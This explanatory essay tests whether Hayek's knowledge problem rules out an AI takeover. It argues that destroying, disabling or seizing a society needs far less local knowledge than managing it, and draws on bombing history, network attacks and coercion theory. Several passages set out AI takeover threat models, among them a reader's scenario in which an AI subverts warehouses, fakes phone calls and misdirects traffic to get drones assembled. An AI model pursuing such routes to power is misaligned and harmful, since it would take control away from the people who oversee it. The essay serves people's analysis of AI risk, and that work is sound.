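# Whether seizing or destroying a society needs far less local knowledge than governing it

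## The knowledge problem and the argument that it rules out an AI takeover

The knowledge problem is an argument in economics about the limits of central planning. Friedrich Hayek gave it its classic form in 1945, when he argued that an economy runs on knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that nobody can pass all of it to one planner. Hayek was writing about socialism, but more recently some writers have applied his argument to artificial intelligence. They reason that if a planning board could never know enough to run an economy, neither could a machine, and so people need not fear an AI takeover. In this debate, a takeover means that an AI system gains power over humanity that humans cannot take back.

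Critics answer that breaking things, killing people and seizing offices may take far less of this scattered knowledge than running a country does. Both sides draw on Hayek's work.

### What Hayek claimed

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody ever has all the information needed to plan an economy. Each person has only a few pieces of it, which are incomplete and often contradict the pieces others have. He conceded to the planners that if one mind knew all of a society's resources, its techniques and what everyone wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. Economists had already worked out that, in the best allocation, the rate at which one good can substitute for another at the margin must be the same in every use of the two.

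Hayek distinguished this kind of knowledge from scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. He allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though someone would still have to choose the experts. This report uses "general knowledge" to mean knowledge that holds everywhere, including science, mathematics and the code of a widely used program.

The experts lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", or local knowledge for short. In Hayek's examples, somebody knows that a machine is standing half idle, that a colleague's skill is going to waste, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when deliveries stop. A shipper makes his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. An estate agent knows little except which opportunities are open this week. Hayek thought that economists looked down on such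 people, and that society needed their knowledge as much as it needed better technology.

The centre cannot simply ask them, for two reasons. The first is that reporting upward relies on statistics, which treat items as alike when they differ in place and quality. A ministry may learn that the country has 40,000 electric motors, but it will not learn that the one in a certain mill overheats by noon, even though a decision about the mill may depend on that fact. The second reason is time. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. Even a highly mechanised factory keeps going through small daily adjustments, with one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver, and a report on yesterday's shortages reaches the ministry too late to help. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, a study of how software firms lose track of what their own staff know,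 treats these as separate problems, since a centre that managed to collect the knowledge would still face the problem of reaction time.

Hayek added that other people can benefit from a person's local knowledge only if they leave the decision to him or get his active cooperation, and he can also keep that knowledge to himself.

Hayek's solution was to leave decisions with the people on the spot and let prices connect them. Suppose a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, and the price rises. A can manufacturer does not need to know which happened. He sees that tin costs more, so he uses less of it or switches to a substitute, whose price then rises too. Tens of thousands of people end up saving tin, although no one has ordered them to and hardly anyone knows the cause. Hayek compared the producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He claimed only that the adjustment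 goes in the right direction, not that it is perfect. Gogoll notes that the mechanism depends on competition and property rights. Economists still argue over whether AI weakens the case against planning, but few dispute that Hayek described a real difficulty.

### Dispersed, local and tacit

Each of Hayek's examples is a fact short enough to send in a text message. The planner's difficulty is that there are so many such facts and they go out of date so quickly. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described knowledge that cannot be put into words.

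Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with cycling and swimming. People who can do these things cannot say how they stay upright or afloat, and may even hold a wholly mistaken theory of it. Similarly, a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. People also cannot fully describe how they tell one face from another. The British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among others. Polanyi argued that even when people teach a skill, their instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by his own effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell him.

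How much this should comfort anyone worried about AI depends on something Polanyi left unclear. *Tacit Knowledge*, a London School of Economics note on his work, distinguishes a weak reading, that a person can follow a rule without being able to state it, from a strong one, that nobody could ever state it. Only the strong reading would put skills out of a computer's reach, and even then only if the computer worked from rules that someone had written down. Recognising faces was one of Polanyi's own examples, and phones now recognise their owners' faces using software that engineers trained on pictures. So AI can acquire tacit knowledge, but any learner, human or machine, needs practice or a great many recorded examples to do so. Polanyi also thought that an art nobody practises for a generation is lost altogether, because no written instructions exist from which to revive it.

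Dispersed, local and tacit knowledge are different things, though writers on this subject often use the terms interchangeably. In a case from Gogoll, a software developer knows that a cache, a store of temporary copies, keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. This knowledge is local because it is true of this system and perhaps not of others. It is not tacit, because she can state it. Whether the delay matters depends on who the users are and what the regulations require, which the product manager knows. The knowledge needed for a sound decision is therefore dispersed, because each of them has only part of it. If the developer could also glance at an error log and sense that the cache was about to fail, without being able to say what gave it away, that skill would be tacit.

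The three kinds of knowledge differ greatly in how hard they are to take without their owners' consent. An intruder who reads the configuration file learns the 72-hour figure. If he also reads the manager's email, he can put the dispersed parts together. But the developer's ability to recognize a failing cache isn't recorded in any file, so he would have to hire her or learn the skill himself.

### From economic planning to world domination

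*Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots* (2016) makes the boldest use of Hayek against AI fears. The Foundation for Economic Education published the essay on July 11, 2016, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reposted it the same year. The essay considers the prospect that clever machines will build cleverer ones and then enslave or exterminate mankind, and answers, "It ain't gonna happen." The reason it gives, taken from Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit*, is that nobody can capture the information in countless millions of separate economic decisions. It also cites *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read's short essay on how making one pencil draws on the unplanned cooperation of millions of people.

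With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. To dominate humanity, an AI would have to direct what people across the world do.
2. To direct them successfully, it would need the knowledge on which their activities run.
3. That knowledge is dispersed among billions of people. Much of it is local and soon out of date, and some of it is tacit.
4. No single mind, however intelligent, can gather such knowledge and act on it in time.
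5. So no AI can direct what people across the world do.
6. So no AI can dominate humanity.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Hayek gives good support to the claims that the knowledge is scattered and that no centre can gather it in time, but not to the opening premise, that dominating people means directing their work. The essay does not defend that premise either. Its subtitle, "No, they will not take over the world and run everything", runs together taking over the world and running everything, which might be different things. The essay also opens by naming two fates, slavery and extinction, but the argument about scattered knowledge bears only on slavery.

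Two further arguments in the essay are weaker. The first is that chaos and quantum randomness would prevent even an omniscient AI from predicting the weather the day after tomorrow, let alone subduing an angry species. But forecasters routinely predict the weather two days ahead fairly well, and unpredictability would also make it harder for humans to defend themselves. The second is that intelligent machines would work out that humans make "very poor slaves, and even worse mortal enemies", and would leave them alone. This assumes that the machines would want human labour or would expect to lose a fight, and whether they would lose is the question in dispute.

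Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, made a more careful case in November 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. He grants far more. Humans have no "special sauce", he writes, and AI may well surpass them at almost all cognitive tasks. What he denies is that one system will master so many fields so quickly that it can take over, which is the scenario in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Lee thinks that chess has led people astray. A chess program sees the whole board and the rules never change, so more computing power and better algorithms keep making it stronger. Wars and inventions are different, because people have to find things out by trying them. Thomas Edison went through 1,600 materials in search of a filament for his light bulb. His argument, again with the steps written out, is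 this:

1. In most tasks that matter, knowledge limits performance at least as much as computing power does.
2. Knowledge of one field is little use in another. A command of French literature does not help anyone design a rocket.
3. The organisations that hold the knowledge will build it into AI systems of their own. Armed forces and weapons makers, in particular, are unlikely to share theirs with a rogue AI.
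4. So there will be many AI systems with different strengths, and none will be far ahead in everything.
5. To take over the world, a single AI would have to be far ahead in everything from invention to military strategy.
6. So no single AI will take over the world.

Lee brings in Hayek only at the end, as a precedent for the mistake of relying on intelligence alone. His main argument is that before an AI could take over, it would have to obtain knowledge that other people hold and would rather not give it. This makes his version harder to dismiss than the 2016 essay, because it does not depend on whether the AI could run the world afterwards. It does assume that a takeover needs a lead in nearly every field, and that the people who have the knowledge will stay unwilling and alert.

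Readers questioned the second of these. One asked what would stop an AI from persuading those people to help. Lee replied in the comments at Understanding AI that the information is scattered throughout an organisation or industry, and that some of it is tacit, so a worker could not pass it on even if he wanted to. He said an AI might get help, but not much faster than a human would, and that a stranger who kept asking oddly specific questions would soon make a company suspicious. The reader was not convinced, given how often large organisations fall for phishing emails.

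In the comments on another of his Understanding AI essays, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers that sets out to build a robot army. He argued that it would need a permit for the factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and somebody would call the government. On a remote island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first. Small secret workshops might produce plenty of small arms, but a global war takes heavier equipment. In a separate comment, a reader argued that an AI would not need an army of loyal human accomplices because it could subvert systems that people already take direction from. A warehouse where the staff pack whatever the computer lists could ship toy robots and drones to gullible people, and faked phone calls could persuade them to assemble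 the machines and turn them loose. A map service could jam the roads by misdirecting drivers. Lee could not see how traffic jams would lead to conquering the world, and he distinguished political disruption from literal extinction. But he agreed with a different reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

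This is a large concession. The permits, the suspicious workers and the missing ports are much less of an obstacle to an AI that already has a post inside the organisation than to one that starts as an outsider and has to gather what it needs in secret.

The general reply to such arguments is that Hayek was writing about planning an economy, which a takeover may not require. His planner has to put every machine and every worker to good use, day after day, while conditions change. An arsonist doesn't have to do this, and neither does a conqueror who collects tribute and lets the conquered keep farming. Hayek's own text leaves room for both. He conceded scientific knowledge to the experts, and much of what makes a weapon work is scientific. He also wrote that a central planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", and a conqueror can do that and stay in power. But some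 takeovers do depend on local knowledge, since someone who plots a coup has to know which officers are loyal. The reply therefore shows that the step from "cannot plan" to "cannot take over" needs its own argument, but not that taking over is easy.

### Five acts that "takeover" lumps together

The word "takeover" covers at least five different acts, which have to be considered separately. Each can be illustrated with a bakery.

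| Act | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Ending the existence of people or things | An arsonist burns the bakery down. |
| Disabling | Stopping a system or group from acting, without necessarily destroying it | Someone cuts the power cable, and the ovens go cold. |
| Seizing | Taking the positions or means from which someone commands others | One partner changes the locks and the bank passwords, and the staff now answer to him. |
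| Ruling | Keeping others obedient and taking what one wants from them, while they go on organising their own work | A racketeer collects an envelope every Friday and leaves the baking to the baker. |
| Managing | Deciding what people produce, how, and who does it | The owner settles how many loaves to bake, with which flour, and who works the night shift. |

The word "governing" causes the most confusion because it covers both ruling and managing. A racketeer and an owner both have power over a bakery, but the racketeer may not know how to bake bread. Hayek's argument clearly applies to doing the owner's job for every firm in the country, but much less clearly to what the racketeer does. The only local knowledge he needs is roughly what the shop takes in each week, how much he can demand before it closes, and whether the baker has a relative in the police.

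In practice, an AI could also perform some of these acts without others. For example, it could disable an army without ever ruling anybody. An AI that killed every human would have no one left to rule, but it would have to keep its own power stations and chip factories running without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Lee and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra debated whether such a self-sufficient AI is near, meaning one with enough machines and infrastructure to survive and multiply if every human died. A claim that the knowledge problem does or does not prevent a takeover is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of the five acts the takeover involves. For each act, the question is what someone must know to do it and how much of that knowledge is local or tacit.

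## Why breaking a working system usually takes less knowledge than running it

Few people doubt that destroying things is easier than making them. The economist Thomas Schelling's example was a house, which takes several man-years to build and which any delinquent can burn down in an hour for the price of a box of matches. The remark comes from the preface to his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reprints. But Schelling was comparing costs. He added that poisoning dogs is cheaper than raising them, and that twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons can destroy more than the same sum in foreign investment can create. A cheap act may still call for a good deal of knowledge, as picking a lock does, so the claim that breaking takes less knowledge needs its own argument:

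1. A working system has few arrangements in which it works and many in which it does not.
2. Knowledge is what lets someone pick out the arrangement he wants.
3. So a goal that many arrangements satisfy takes less knowledge to reach than a goal that only a few satisfy.

An arrangement here means everything that someone could have set differently. In a bakery, that includes the oven temperature, who works the night shift and when the flour arrives.

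Economists have reason to accept the second premise. Romer (1993), in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, distinguished countries that lack objects, such as factories and roads, from countries that lack the knowledge people use to create value in a modern economy. Someone who captures a factory gets the objects but may not know how to use them.

### A production line with 100 dials

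In an invented example, a production line has 100 steps, each with a dial that has 8 settings, only one of which is right. The dials have 8^100 possible combinations, a number with 91 digits, and the line runs only with the one combination in which every dial is right.

Information theorists measure such knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one setting out of eight takes three bits, so an operator needs 300 bits to set up the whole line. In general, if W out of N equally likely arrangements meet a goal, picking one that does takes log₂(N/W) bits.

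If someone who knows nothing about the line spins one dial, the dial lands on a wrong setting 7 times in 8, and the line stops. If he spins three dials, the line stops 511 times in 512. If he can see where a dial is set and moves it to any other setting, the line always stops, even if he doesn't know what that step does. By the formula, reaching a broken arrangement takes practically zero bits, because all the arrangements but one are broken.

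The gap is smaller when more of the settings work. If 7 of the 8 settings at each step work, the operator needs only about 19 bits to run the line, and resetting one step at random stops it only 1 time in 8. Real machines and organisations fall in between, and nobody has counted the arrangements of an actual economy.

In Hayek's picture of an economy, the 300 bits are spread across 100 operators, each of whom knows the 3 bits for her own dial. A planner who wants to set all the dials from the centre has to collect every operator's knowledge. A saboteur needs none of it, and neither does a conqueror who leaves the operators at their posts and takes a share of the output.

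Counting bits measures how much someone has to specify, but not how hard it is to find the right settings. An operator who can test each dial separately needs at most seven tries per dial, or 700 in all. If he can see only whether the whole line runs, he could try combinations for the age of the universe. The count also leaves out what the saboteur had to know to get past the guard and reach the dial.

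Measuring knowledge in bits also doesn't distinguish local knowledge from general knowledge, and very destructive acts can take a great deal of general knowledge. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out how implausible the Hiroshima bomb would sound to anyone who had never heard of nuclear weapons. Bringing together two inert lumps, each small enough for one person to carry, destroys a city. To see that this is possible, a person has to understand relativity, particle physics and how branching processes grow. But physics is the same in every city, so the bomb's makers did not need to learn how Hiroshima's workshops ran to destroy them.

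### Weak links

The imaginary line is easy to stop because every step in it is necessary, so a saboteur has to spoil only one. Engineers face the same problem with ordinary failures. If a machine has 1,000 necessary parts that fail independently, and each part works 99.9% of the time, the machine works only 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of the time. To get it working 90% of the time, its makers have to cut the failure rate of every part to about a tenth of what it was.

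The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of wages and development on this kind of multiplication. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one kind of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In his model, a firm's expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

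Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, and α determines how much extra capital adds to output. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if nobody made mistakes. Each q is one worker's skill, measured as the average share of the product's full value that remains after his work. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins the product one time in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off its value. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent and that a firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

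Small differences in skill then have large effects. With ten tasks, a team whose members all have a q of 0.95 keeps about 60% of the product's value, and a team at 0.90 keeps about 35%. Kremer thinks this may help explain Gregory Clark's finding about early twentieth-century textile mills. Mills around the world used the same equipment, yet one worker in New England did as much as 1.5 in Britain, 2.3 in Germany and nearly 6 in Greece, Japan, India or China. Effort and work habits may account for part of that difference, and Kremer allows that each fact he cites could have other causes. Still, the mills are good evidence that having the machines isn't enough to get the output.

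Kremer's formula applies to sabotage, though he was not writing about it. One worker with a q of zero brings output to zero, however skilled the others are. His model also implies that firms will put skilled workers together, because a good worker adds most where everyone else is good too. For the same reason, a botched task does the most damage in the best firms. In a variant of the model, the tasks come one after another, and workers can catch a defect before anyone wastes more work on it. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. Such inspection limits the damage from an early mistake, but a late mistake still ruins all the earlier work.

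Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, applied similar reasoning to people in *When Technology Overtakes Security* (2013). He argued that as a group grows and it becomes easier for one member to destroy the whole group, it becomes almost certain that somebody will. If a million people could each do it, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying, the odds that at least one would try are about 63%. The group's survival would depend on all million people holding back. This calculation assumes, but does not show, that one person could get weapons capable of destroying everyone.

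### When the target has substitutes

The argument reverses when the target has substitutes. Suppose a city has 20 bakeries, any one of which could feed it, and an attacker strikes each blindly, with a one-half chance of disabling it. Of the 2^20 possible combinations of working and disabled bakeries, only one leaves the city without bread, so the attack succeeds about once in a million attempts. Because nearly every arrangement works, the first premise is false here, and the attacker is the one who needs 20 bits of information.

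He also has an O-ring problem of his own, because all 20 of his tasks must succeed. If he has a 90% chance of finding and wrecking each bakery, he has only a 12% chance of getting them all. To have even odds, he needs about 97% at each one. He even has to find the oven in the school kitchen, and people may build new ovens while he works through his list, as wartime economies have often replaced what their enemies bombed. The same arithmetic applies to an attempt to kill all of humanity, with each group of survivors in place of a bakery.

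Whether breaking a system takes less knowledge than running it depends on what the attacker wants to break. Anyone can stop one bakery, but to deprive a city of bread, an attacker has to know about every source of it. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later economic model of development, covers both cases. When a producer's inputs complement each other, a problem anywhere in the supply chain cuts output substantially. But total output depends disproportionately on the most productive suppliers when consumers can easily switch between goods, so losing an unproductive supplier hardly matters.

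The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the bakeries failing independently. If all 20 buy their flour from one mill, an attacker can stop them all by disabling the mill, and needs to know one fact instead of 20. An attacker with a weapon that covers the entire city doesn't need a list of bakeries.

Most real systems have both weak links and substitutes, and an attacker gains a lot by knowing which parts are which. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) measured this advantage by deleting nodes from a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and calculating the average length of the shortest path between those that remained. Deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random made no difference. Deleting the best-connected 2.5%, about 155 nodes, made the average path more than three times as long, and at around 3% the network broke into fragments. In an artificial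 network where every node has roughly the same number of links, it hardly mattered whether the deleted nodes were the best connected or chosen at random, so knowledge helped the attacker only where some nodes were much more important than others.

*Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, which reports a similar simulation, describes such an attacker as well informed about the structure of the whole network. That is local knowledge, but it may be easy to get, since Albert and her colleagues used a map that a research laboratory had already compiled. The simulations probably exaggerate the damage, because nobody in them repairs anything. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, acknowledges that the robustness of a real network almost always depends on how it behaves over time, which such studies leave out.

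Attackers can also misjudge which parts of a system matter. Nielsen notes that during the Second World War, the German High Command did not appreciate how important radar stations were to Britain's air defence, so it put too little effort into destroying the towers.

### Timing, repairs and mistakes

Conditions keep changing, as Hayek stressed, so an operator has to keep adjusting the system. Counting arrangements leaves this out because it treats running a system as something a person does once. Suppose that each day one of the 100 dials needs a new setting. Finding out which dial to turn and where to set it takes roughly 10 bits. Over a year that comes to about 3,500 bits, more than ten times what it took to set up the line, and much of that knowledge is useless by the following week.

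A saboteur needs only one attack that works and can choose when and how to make it, while a defender has to guard against every kind of attack. Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, gives this as one of the main reasons why attack is easier than defence on the Internet, along with the complexity of modern networks. Ramos and Kreinovich, in *Why Cyberattacks Are Easier Than Cyberdefense*, start from the fact that it is often easy to check whether a particular attack succeeds. An attacker can therefore keep trying until one does.

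But none of these writers thinks attackers have the advantage everywhere. Ramos and Kreinovich say that defence is generally easier in ordinary warfare. Schneier, drawing on an article by Rebecca Slayton in *International Security*, writes that attack and defence are more evenly balanced when governments attack each other's computers, and that such attacks do not happen unexpectedly.

The saboteur's advantage also shrinks if he wants the system to stay broken, because the operators can repair it. If they can find the dial he changed and reset it within an hour, a saboteur who wants the line idle for a year has to return repeatedly or stop them from reaching the dial. Either way, he has to keep working for as long as they do and keep up with whatever they change.

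Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that it is much easier to start a fire than to defend against one. Any child can start a fire, but societies contain the danger without making matches safe, by changing what buildings are made of, installing alarms and enforcing fire codes. In the United States, this cost more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Nielsen worries that institutions could not adapt quickly enough if AI sped up the discovery of new dangers.

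Mistakes also usually harm the breaker less. An operator who sets a dial wrongly stops the line, but a saboteur who spins it blindly and happens to land on the right setting can spin again, and two spins give him a 63 in 64 chance of stopping the line. Even a serious design error may not prevent a weapon from serving its purpose. Nielsen gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers wrongly believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would play no part in the explosion, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. It still worked as a bomb, whereas an error that large by the engineers of a power station would probably have wrecked the station.

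The fallout from Castle Bravo also caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, which its designers had not intended. Errors matter little to someone breaking a system only if he does not care what else he breaks and can survive a failed attempt. A burglar who sets off the alarm, or an officer who invites the wrong colleague to join a coup, may not get a second try.

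### What entropy does not show

Some writers appeal to physics instead. Schneier wrote in 2013 that attackers have entropy on their side, because destroying something is easier than preventing the destruction or recovering from it. Entropy roughly reflects how many microscopic arrangements of a thing's particles and energy are compatible with its overall state. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy never decreases in an isolated system. The argument about dials also involves counting arrangements, but the second law does little to support it.

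A society is not an isolated system. IFLScience's *Why does everything eventually become disordered* points out that sunlight reaches the Earth from outside, and that plants have long used it to build ordered structures. A Scientific American article adds that classical thermodynamics applies to systems in equilibrium, and that systems far from equilibrium often behave in ways that contradict the idea of steadily growing disorder.

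The second law also can't be used to predict when a change will happen. It allows a wooden house surrounded by air to burn at any time, yet the house may stand for a century. Most such changes need an initial input of energy, which chemists call activation energy. The chemist Frank Lambert argues that this requirement almost always protects people and their possessions from disasters that the second law predicts. The delinquent with the matches supplies that energy, and whether he gets the chance doesn't depend on entropy.

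The word "entropy" also causes confusion because it names two different quantities. Resilience's *Elusive Entropy* recounts that when Claude Shannon needed a name for his measure of information in the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann advised him to call it entropy because nobody knew what entropy was, so he would always win the argument. The article notes that only thermodynamic entropy has to obey the second law of thermodynamics. The 300 bits for the production line are a measure of Shannon's entropy. A dial on the wrong number is physically no more disordered than a dial on the right one, and the line stops because of what its makers use the dial for.

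Schneier himself thought that society had mostly won so far, because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. His example was that the United States survived Hurricane Katrina's devastation of New Orleans. Substitutes and repairs, unlike a general tendency towards disorder, can explain that kind of survival. He expected the balance to shift towards attackers as weapons improved, but that is a forecast about technology.

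### Why a threat takes more knowledge than the damage

Someone who can destroy a thing can also threaten to destroy it, and so get people to do what he wants. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, traces the modern study of such threats to Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. In the chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling separates brute force from coercion. An army that can overcome an enemy's strength can use brute force to seize territory, or to disarm, expel or exterminate people, without caring what they want. Coercion uses the power to hurt, and it depends on what the victim wants and fears.

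Schelling wrote that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." A fighter can knock a man out with a blow, but to get him to jail, he needs the man to walk. He can use a "come-along" hold, which hurts until the prisoner moves in the right direction.

Coercing someone with a threat takes knowledge that doing the damage does not. An arsonist can burn down a bakery without knowing what its owner values or fears, but someone who threatens to burn it down has to know both. An owner who hopes to collect on his fire insurance will not pay anyone to spare his bakery. The victim also has to understand what he is supposed to do and believe that doing it will save him, since he has no reason to obey if he expects the same harm either way. Complying must be less bad for him than the harm, so whoever sets the demand needs some idea of how bad each would be. Someone also has to find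 out whether he complied, although Schelling does not put it this way.

Anyone who wants to coerce a government also has to know what would move the people who decide. When German bombers attacked London in 1940, the bombs terrified the people under them. Schelling observes that for Winston Churchill's government, the bombs were mainly a cause of inefficiency, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Fear of a few casualties was not going to change Churchill's decisions.

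Some of this knowledge is general, because nearly everyone fears death and loves their children. During the Mexican War, the American general Winfield Scott shelled the city of Vera Cruz for two days. When the foreign consuls asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave, he refused, counting on pressure from inside the city to force its surrender. He did not need to know much about anyone in particular. Genghis Khan needed slightly more knowledge, because his method involved identifying people's favourite sons. According to a history that Schelling quotes, he forced captives, including these sons and old fathers, to march ahead of his army.

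Someone making a threat needs far less knowledge than a manager does, because the victim supplies most of it. A guard can use a painful come-along hold to make a prisoner walk because the prisoner already knows how. Schelling, writing during the Cold War, said everyone took for granted that the United States could destroy a large part of Russia. But he thought it virtually impossible for Americans to conquer the country and use its economic assets, except by threatening disaster to make the Russians comply.

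This gives the person making the threat a reason to limit the damage, since he needs someone left who can obey. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes a later passage of the book, in which Schelling noted that the United States wanted Japan to have a government that could order its soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. Without one, American forces might have had to defeat the garrisons island by island.

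## Damage aimed at a chosen effect and damage that is not

Someone who makes a threat uses damage to get something else, but damage can also serve a further purpose without a threat. A vandal who throws a brick through a bakery window just to break something does untargeted damage, because any window will do. A rival who wants the bakery to lose its contract with a hotel is aiming at an effect. He has to know which oven bakes the hotel's rolls, whether the baker can borrow another, and how many late deliveries the hotel will tolerate. Most of what he needs to know is what other people will do after the oven breaks.

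Governments have tried to damage each other's economies. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, defines economic warfare as weakening an enemy's fighting power by attacking the supply chains behind its forces instead of the forces themselves. According to a VoxEU commentary on the economist Mancur Olson's work, bombing a factory is a tactical success if it destroys the factory, but a strategic success only if it weakens the enemy's army.

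### The bombing of German cities

Early in the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force tried to hit particular German oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night. Bomber crews could not find the plants often enough, so the air force began targeting whole cities instead.

Much of what historians know about the results comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of civilians and servicemen who followed the Allied armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned thousands of Germans. Their summary report of September 1945, reprinted by Air University Press in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), calls the Hamburg raids of summer 1943 perhaps the most devastating attack on any one city. The bombers destroyed about a third of Hamburg's houses in three nights. German estimates at the time were 60,000 to 100,000 dead, though historians now think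 about 40,000 died. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like these might end the war quickly.

The crews needed to know little about Hamburg except where it was. But until the autumn of 1944, the city raids did little to reduce German war production. The Survey traced output in ten bombed cities and found that it usually dropped moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Factories tended to be on the edge of town, where they escaped the worst damage. Nor did the raids make Germans stop fighting. People lost faith in victory and wanted the war to end, and in 1944 the police arrested one German in every thousand for a political offence, but most workers kept turning up for work. The raids succeeded in wrecking houses, but by the autumn of 1944 they had failed as a way to reduce the supply of tanks or force a surrender.

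### Schweinfurt

The American air force expected to do better by flying in daylight and attacking industries that Germany could not do without. It had help choosing them from the Enemy Objectives Unit, a small American office in London staffed mainly by economists. A member recalls in CIA's *Waging Economic Warfare London* that their task was to develop criteria for preferring one group of targets to another, and one target within a group to the next. According to CIA's *Beginnings of Air Targeting*, many others also had a say, and the only operation for which the unit might claim sole credit was an attack on bridges before the Normandy landings. The Allies formally launched their combined bomber offensive in June 1943, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes target selection as the essence of the detailed planning.

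The plan gave priority to aircraft factories and also targeted ball bearings, the rings of steel balls that let a shaft turn with little friction. Tanks, aircraft engines and machine tools use them. About half of Germany's supply came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. The Survey later agreed with the planners that Germany could not have fought without enough bearings.

On August 17, 1943, 200 bombers attacked the bearing plants at Schweinfurt, and 36 of them were lost. In September, output there was 35% of its earlier level. If plants elsewhere kept producing at the same rate, Germany had lost about a third of its bearing production. On October 14, another 228 bombers severely damaged the plants again, but the Americans lost 62 planes, and 138 more returned damaged. At that rate, only about one crew in five would have survived five missions. The Americans stopped sending bombers so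 far without fighter escort and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

During the pause, the German government appointed an official who could requisition men and materials ahead of everyone else. The machines in the factories were much tougher than the buildings around them. Manufacturers drew on large stocks, redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and spread production over more sites. By the autumn of 1944, despite further raids, output had returned to its earlier level. After examining the records and questioning the officials responsible, the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

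### What the planners did not know

Olson offered an explanation in a 1962 paper, *The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive*. As VoxEU summarises it, much of Germany's supply of ball bearings went into machines that could have run on plain bearings, which have no balls. When supply fell, manufacturers switched to plain bearings where they could and saved the ball bearings for machines that needed them. They also moved workers and capital from less important jobs to rebuild the lost capacity.

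Olson criticised planners who relied on input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed. These tables treat the amount of each input an industry needs per unit of output as fixed. On that assumption, a country that loses a third of its bearings builds a third fewer tanks. But suppose, with invented figures, that a country uses 100,000 bearings a month and that plain bearings could replace all but 40,000 of them. Losing a third would leave about 67,000, more than enough for the essential uses. Bombers would have to destroy over 60% of the supply, and the country would have to use up its stocks, before any essential machine went without.

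An attacker therefore has to know the 40,000 figure, which no table listed. It depended on which gearboxes would tolerate a plain bearing. How long the country could wait for new plants depended on what each firm had in its storeroom and which buildings could house the rescued machines. All of this is local knowledge in Hayek's sense. Probably nobody in Berlin knew all of it either, but nobody there needed to, because each firm could act on the part it knew. The analysts in London, however, had to guess what all the firms together would do.

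Another explanation for the failure is that the Americans chose the right target but gave up too soon. Speer wrote in his memoirs that continued attacks on the bearing plants would have stopped arms production within about four months. The Survey's evidence shows that two heavy raids and a long pause were not enough, but nobody knows what six raids in a row would have done. The Survey also found that much of German industry worked only one shift a day and that there were plenty of idle machines. Bearings might have mattered more in an economy already at its limit.

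### Why the oil raids worked

Oil was such a case, because Germany had been short of it throughout the war. Nearly all its aviation fuel came from 13 large synthetic-fuel plants. The plants were producing an average of 316,000 tons a month when Allied bombers turned to them in May 1944. By September, they were producing 17,000. The Germans put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs and new sites, but the plants were too big and complex to break up and scatter. By December, the German army was counting on captured Allied fuel for its offensive in the Ardennes. The following spring, it massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but they had no petrol, so the Russians overran them.

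The attackers did not need to know much about the German economy for this. They needed to know that Germany had little oil to spare and where to find the plants, which were some of the largest industrial sites in the country. They also needed the strength to attack repeatedly. Leuna, the biggest plant, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid, and it took 22 attacks over a year to hold it to an average of 9% of capacity. The bombers dropped 18,328 tons on Leuna alone, one and a half times as much as on Schweinfurt.

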